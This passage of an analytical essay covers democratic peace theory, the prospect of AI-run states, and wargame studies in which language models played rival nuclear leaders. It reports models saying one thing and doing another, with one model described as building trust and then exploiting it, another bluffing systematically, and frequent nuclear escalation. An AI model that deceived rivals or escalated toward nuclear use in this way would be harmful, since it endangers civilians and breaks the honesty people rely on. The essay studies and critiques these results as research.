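In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) doubts that automation will produce the quick, easy victories that might tempt a government into war. AI works well in business when reliable data is plentiful and people agree on what they want. Both depend on strong institutions, such as shared technical standards, enforceable contracts and settled ways of making decisions. War tends to destroy these conditions because enemies hide and lie, each war differs from the last, and people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for.

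Lindsay's main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on its software, arguing that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before the war in which it had to work. An enemy could also change its weapons on the day of an attack. Lindsay expects AI to be most useful in the parts of military life that resemble peace, such as supply, administration and intelligence, and in the surveillance of a state's own citizens.

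He thinks an enemy facing robots would avoid them. It might attack civilians, fight where there are no robots, or drag the war out to find out how much its opponent is willing to suffer. Simmons-Edler and colleagues similarly expect weak states to respond to robot armies with terrorism, since they can no longer deter an attack by killing soldiers. A limited war could then last longer and hurt civilians more, even if the robots won every battle.

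If this is right, automation would shift the harm of war from soldiers to civilians as much as remove it. Voters would have a new reason to object, and those who live in cities might object more strongly than they did when volunteers were dying abroad. Their objections would restrain leaders only where voters can still remove someone from power. Lindsay's forecast also relies partly on the limits of AI in 2023, which he described as a tool for prediction that needed people to supply the judgement. Systems that can plan and act over long periods weaken this part of his argument, but an enemy would still have the same reasons to avoid robots.

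### What each explanation predicts for AI-run states

The last column of the table describes case 3, in which AI systems make the decisions and no human group can remove them. Its entries are inferences, because none of these theories was written for AI-run states.

| What keeps democracies at peace | Does it need a public that can punish? | Evidence that would favour it | Prediction for an AI-run state |
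|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who bear the costs | Yes | The same country uses force more often after it ends conscription | More wars with everyone |
| Supporters who abandon losers | Yes | Leaders who cannot run again take on riskier wars | Less care in choosing wars, unless the systems are built to avoid defeat |
| Credible signals | Yes | Rivals cite a leader's problems at home when they give way | More wars through misjudgement |
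| Shared norms | Only if voters enforce them | Leaders who cannot run again are just as gentle with other democracies | Depends on training, and on whether democracies trust the state |
| Trade and finance | No | Rich, open autocracies also avoid fighting each other | Peace while the state has much to lose abroad |
| Power and alliances | No | Democracies fight each other once they lose a common enemy | Little change |

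The finding on term limits favours explanations that depend on voters, and Imai and Lo's result makes it hard to attribute the peace between democracies entirely to trade or alliances. Neither shows how quickly a peace would end if the public lost its power. Two countries that have been at peace for generations may have open borders, joint industries and no plans to fight each other, all of which could outlast the elections that helped create them.

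Kargil shows how hard it is to test the explanations on a single case. India and Pakistan were poor and traded little, so Gartzke's theory would not predict peace. Accountability theories would not predict it either, because Pakistan's elected government had weak control over its army, which led the operation and overthrew the government a few months later.

In case 1, where voters can still remove the government, the selectorate model predicts little change as long as voters blame ministers for the AI systems' defeats. Ministers would then want systems that avoid wars they might lose. Robots that reduced soldiers' deaths would weaken the restraint Kant described, but not the penalty ministers face for losing.

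In case 2, human rulers no longer need the public, and their winning coalition may shrink to a dozen people. Dictators in the model limit their war effort because it would reduce their supporters' rewards. A ruler with automated factories might be able to afford both the war effort and the rewards. He could then fight as hard as a democracy and still stay in power after a defeat. The model does not predict this combination in human governments, and it would be dangerous for his neighbours.

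In case 3 there is no winning coalition to reward or lose, so the model does not predict how hard the state would fight or which wars it would choose. The state's designers might build in a democracy's caution about defeat. They might also commit it to resist any attack with all its resources, making it as unattractive a target as a democracy is in the model. Other governments would still have to believe that these instructions existed and that nobody had changed them.

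Trade would restrain an AI-run state only if the state had something to lose from a break in trade. A state that depended on a few foreign suppliers for its chips would have good reason to stay on good terms with them, but by Kleinberg and colleagues' reasoning it would be less safe than one that traded widely. Trade might do little to restrain a state that made its own chips and ran its own factories.

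Norms are the least predictable. Developers could train AI systems to settle disputes by compromise, and the systems might do so more consistently than the governments that conquered Tunisia and Afghanistan. But the peace Owen describes also requires democracies to recognise the other state as a democracy. If an AI-run state went on holding elections, foreign politicians would probably disagree about whether it was one, as American parties disagreed about Britain and France in the 1790s.

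## How AI models signal and escalate in simulated crises

Simulated crises give an early look at how AI systems make threats and whether they carry them out. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play opposing national leaders.

The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair played six times, and each model played itself once. In each game, they led two fictional nuclear powers in a struggle over territory. One power had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

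On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose both a public signal of what it intended to do and the action it actually took. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's cities. Payne gave each option a number, which the models did not see: 60 for artillery exchanges on the border, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a first nuclear strike on a military target, and 1,000 for full nuclear war.

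### Did the models do what they said?

Payne counted an action as matching the signal if the two were within 50 points of each other. He also had the models rate how much they could trust each other's signals.

| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did what it signalled | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Went further than it signalled | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Did less than it signalled | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
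| Rivals rated its signals highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Rivals rated its signals not credible | 8% | 9% | 21% |

Claude and GPT-5.2 mostly kept their word even though nobody could remove them for breaking it, and their rivals trusted them more than they trusted Gemini. Only the third row resembles backing down in Fearon's sense. A leader who goes further than he announced has misled his rival, but he has not made an empty threat.

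Payne breaks the figures down by level of escalation only for Claude. Claude's actions below 200 matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. Between 200 and 500, its actions matched its signals 27 per cent of the time and went further 70 per cent of the time. Above 500, they matched 40 per cent of the time and went further 60 per cent of the time. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later.

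Some of the pattern may come from the way he counted. A 50-point margin is lenient at the bottom of the scale and strict at the top. A model that announced artillery exchanges and then launched an all-out conventional war would count as keeping its word, because the two actions are only 40 points apart. A model that announced a first nuclear strike and then took the next step up, an attack on a base in the rival's homeland, would count as breaking its word, because those actions are 125 points apart.

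Payne also sorts these figures by what Claude did, not by what it threatened. Suppose a leader threatens a nuclear attack ten times and carries it out five times. If we sort by action, the top level contains five threats carried out and no bluffs, because the five empty threats are counted under the milder actions he took instead. Payne reports no bluffs by Claude above 500, but we can't tell from this how many of its nuclear threats it carried out.

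It is also unclear whether a signal could influence the rival on the turn when a model sent it. Payne describes signals in one appendix as a way to communicate within a turn, but writes in another that the rival saw the signal only on the next turn, along with the action. If the second account is right, signals could build a reputation but gave the rival no chance to yield before the action.

### What a record of kept or broken signals was worth

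The models also made conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), which are closer to the threats in Fearon's theory. Payne counted 285 of these, and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. He concludes that threats usually fail. Judging whether they had any effect would also require knowing how often rivals de-escalated when they had not been threatened.

GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often did not back them up. Its rivals noticed, and Claude described it at one point as a systematic bluffer. Claude made only 34 threats and kept closer to them. Yet rivals de-escalated after 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 per cent of Claude's. A record of empty threats changed what rivals wrote about a model much more than it changed how often they gave way. (Claude's figure rests on about ten cases, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.)

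A record of restraint seems to have mattered more. Being believed helps a state only if it makes others cautious. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually promised moderate action and then took it, so its rivals concluded that they could escalate safely, and it lost.

Payne's most striking example of deception is weaker than it looks, because a simulated accident caused the mismatch between GPT-5.2's signal and its action. In one game, GPT-5.2 appeared restrained for 18 turns and then destroyed Gemini on the nineteenth, when Payne records a signal of 725 and an action of 1,000. GPT-5.2 had chosen 725, a limited nuclear campaign, as it signalled. But the simulation sometimes raised nuclear-level actions at random to imitate accidents, and it raised this one to full nuclear war. Gemini's mistake was to rely on GPT-5.2's past behaviour, which led it to expect a conventional attack.

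He also argues that mutual credibility speeds up conflict, citing a game between two copies of Claude that rated each other as highly credible and finished in seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, and they played for 40 turns without going beyond hints that they might use nuclear weapons. With only one game of each kind, which model was playing explains the difference at least as well as credibility does.

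### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games were open-ended and could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had an announced deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the state holding more territory would win. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its average action rose from 78, roughly a major conventional offensive, to 200, which is beyond moving nuclear weapons to the front. Claude's average rose only from 187 to 198, and Gemini's hardly changed. Rivals rated GPT-5.2's resolve highly credible 67 per cent of the time with a deadline, up from 43 per cent without one.

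On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had decided to use a nuclear weapon because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Tests without a deadline would have made the model look much safer than it was.

However, the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the models were told that whichever side struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.

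*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) did separate them, in a much simpler game. In each period two models choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends once either attacks. The best outcome is to attack a peaceful rival, and the worst is to be attacked while doing nothing. Both models do better if neither attacks than if both attack. Four models played 80 games of each version. War broke out in 65 per cent of games when the models did not know how long the game could last, and in every game when they knew it could last at most ten periods.

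Standard theory predicts this. In the last period there is no future cooperation to protect, so each side attacks. Because each side expects that attack, neither has a reason to wait for it, and the same reasoning carries back to the start. An audience could add consequences after the last period. A human leader who breaks his word on the last day of a crisis still has to face voters, whereas nothing after the final turn matters to a model in these games.

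In another version, Chupilkin let the models send public messages that did not bind them, and war fell to 42.5 per cent of games. Nearly all the wars in both versions began in the first period, before either model could have read a message. The fall must therefore have come mostly from telling the models that they would be able to talk, rather than from any promises they made.

### What the 95 per cent figure counts

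Many accounts of Payne's study say that AI models went nuclear in 95 per cent of games, but they differ on what "went nuclear" means. His university, King's College London, announced the study under the headline *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), but the announcement quotes Payne using the same figure for the actual use of tactical nuclear weapons. The paper contains both claims.

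Both figures can be right, and each would be 20 games out of 21. In 20 games both sides at least raised the possibility of using nuclear weapons, and in 20 games at least one side took an action numbered 450 or higher. Individual models reached 450 less often. Claude did so in 86 per cent of its appearances, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent.

But the second claim probably overstates how often the models decided to use a nuclear weapon. Two of the options above 450 are threats to destroy cities, not strikes. Payne mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If no strike followed in those games, the number with actual use would fall to 17 of 21. His totals also include accidents. He records GPT-5.2 as reaching full nuclear war in 14 per cent of its appearances, but accidents caused both cases. Only Gemini chose full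 nuclear war, which it did once.

The share is also different when counted by decision. Payne lists 28 actions at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if every final move in every game also reached that level, such actions would make up only about 11 per cent of the 658 decisions.

### Was there an audience in the games?

Payne's simulation looks like case 3 because no rule let anyone at home remove a leader. But the descriptions he gave the models suggest domestic pressure. One leader is a president "elected on promises of vigor and confronting adversaries" who worries about looking weak. The other is a party leader whose regime's legitimacy depends on standing up to the great powers. In the story about an alliance, the audience is foreign. Three allied countries and the world's media are watching, and allies will defect if the leader backs down.

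The regime-survival story comes closest to a domestic one. The leader is told that the enemy has infiltrated his security services and is preparing a coup, and that defeat will mean prison or execution. But the plotters are enemy agents, not citizens or officials who would punish him for breaking his word, and he would be in the same danger if he had never made a threat.

Payne did not vary any of this on its own, so his study cannot show what effect a domestic audience would have. It also does not show how models behave without one, because the models were playing leaders who had reasons to care what people at home thought. During one game, for example, Claude judged that GPT-5.2's leadership was "trapped by domestic constraints".

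Models also apply this idea to real governments. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), models analysed a war involving Iran as it unfolded. They often reasoned that a new and untested ruler in an authoritarian state would escalate to avoid looking weak. This suggests that an AI system trained on human writing might act as though it had an audience even when nobody could punish it. Its rivals could not count on this behaviour, since different instructions might remove it.

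### A game that rewards escalation

None of the models ever chose one of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing, which Payne finds somewhat alarming. Backing down should carry little political penalty in a state without a domestic audience, so one might have expected the models to do it more often.

The scoring offers a simpler explanation. On each turn, the state that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A threat to destroy cities scored no higher than a lesser nuclear threat until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules rewarded using one. Nuclear war reduced both sides' forces, but deaths did not affect the score. The models received the results of each turn but not the scoring values, and could infer from those results which actions were rewarded.

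Two other studies tested GPT-5.2 under very different rules. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 short crises written by experts and asked them to recommend one of five responses. There was no winner. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) told models that their leaders expected them to win and gave them a single move against a rival without nuclear weapons, in a game where launching a nuclear attack won at once.

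| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one response, with nothing to win | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Win territory over many turns | 450 or above at least once in 64% of appearances |
| Touchent | Make one move, where launching wins | 93–100% of answers |

The same model can look almost pacifist or almost certain to launch. Touchent's models recognized that they were in a game when they launched, and several refused to answer when he asked directly whether to strike. None of the three figures is therefore a good estimate of what GPT-5.2 would do if it actually advised a government.

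Smaller changes also affect the models' choices. In Touchent's test of a situation where its country was already sure to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. In Jensen and colleagues' study, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. The models gave the same answer in all five runs of an identical question only 43 per cent of the time.

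A rival would struggle to learn an AI-run state's resolve by testing a copy of its system. The tests would produce probabilities that could shift with the wording of the question or the language in which the system reasoned. The rival would need to know the system's real instructions as well as the model.

Older studies found similar instability. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days in 2024. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, all escalated at first, in no predictable pattern, even when the game began without a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation and that nuclear attacks were rare.

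### Compared with whom?

Clark reported in *Import AI 446*, a newsletter on AI research, that Payne's models used nuclear weapons earlier and more often than humans "in the same scenarios", but no humans played those scenarios. The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 is not a fair comparison either, because real leaders do not win by collecting points.

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues directly compared national-security experts with older models by having both play the same crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, models can be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shift with the scenario. That game had no nuclear options, so it does not show whether people would have been more restrained than Payne's models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) has since compared models with groups of students in four simulations, and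 *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' moves in a dispute over Greenland with what governments did in crises from 1945 to 2015.

### Running the same crisis with and without an audience

None of the studies by Payne, Jensen and colleagues, Touchent, and Chupilkin compared a leader who can lose office with one who cannot, which is the comparison that matters most here. Chupilkin says such experiments could explore domestic audience costs, and the following design would do so.

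Two models would play the same crisis many times. The first would make a public threat, and the second would read it and decide whether to give way. If the second resisted, the first would either fight or back down. In half the games, backing down would carry a fixed chance that another model replaced the first as leader for the rest of the game. In the other half, the first model would stay in power whatever it did. The scenarios would otherwise be identical, with no mention of elections, legacies or watching allies.

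The experimenter would separately vary what the rival heard about the leader's position, and would tell the leader what the rival had heard.

| | Rival hears that the leader can lose office | Rival hears that nobody can remove the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader can lose office** | Visible audience | Hidden audience |
| **Nobody can remove the leader** | Sham audience | No audience |

Comparing the rows would show whether the risk of removal makes a model keep its word, and comparing the columns whether rivals give way more often when they think an audience exists. Fearon's theory predicts both effects, but the sceptics would expect little difference between the columns.

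The prospect of being replaced may not affect how a model plays, so some games should instruct the leader to try to stay in office, and others should omit that instruction. Comparing them would show whether an audience has any effect without the instruction.

A fixed chance of removal is crude, but models would be poor substitutes for the public. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave models the survey records of real people on a citizens' panel about a nuclear power plant. The simulated groups' opinions were off by an average of 10 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model, and did not change in the way the real panel's had. Later versions of the experiment could let human volunteers vote on whether to keep the leader.

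Twenty-one games would be far too few to show whether leaders back down less often when an audience can remove them. Suppose they backed down from 30 per cent of the threats that rivals resisted without such an audience, and from 20 per cent with one. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference reliably would take about 290 resisted threats in each case. This is feasible, given that Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers.

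The score should also penalize both sides for war, so that more than territory counts, and players should not know how long the game will last. People should play some of the games under the same rules. If models without an audience broke no more threats than people with an audience, training might be able to replace some of the discipline that voters are supposed to provide.
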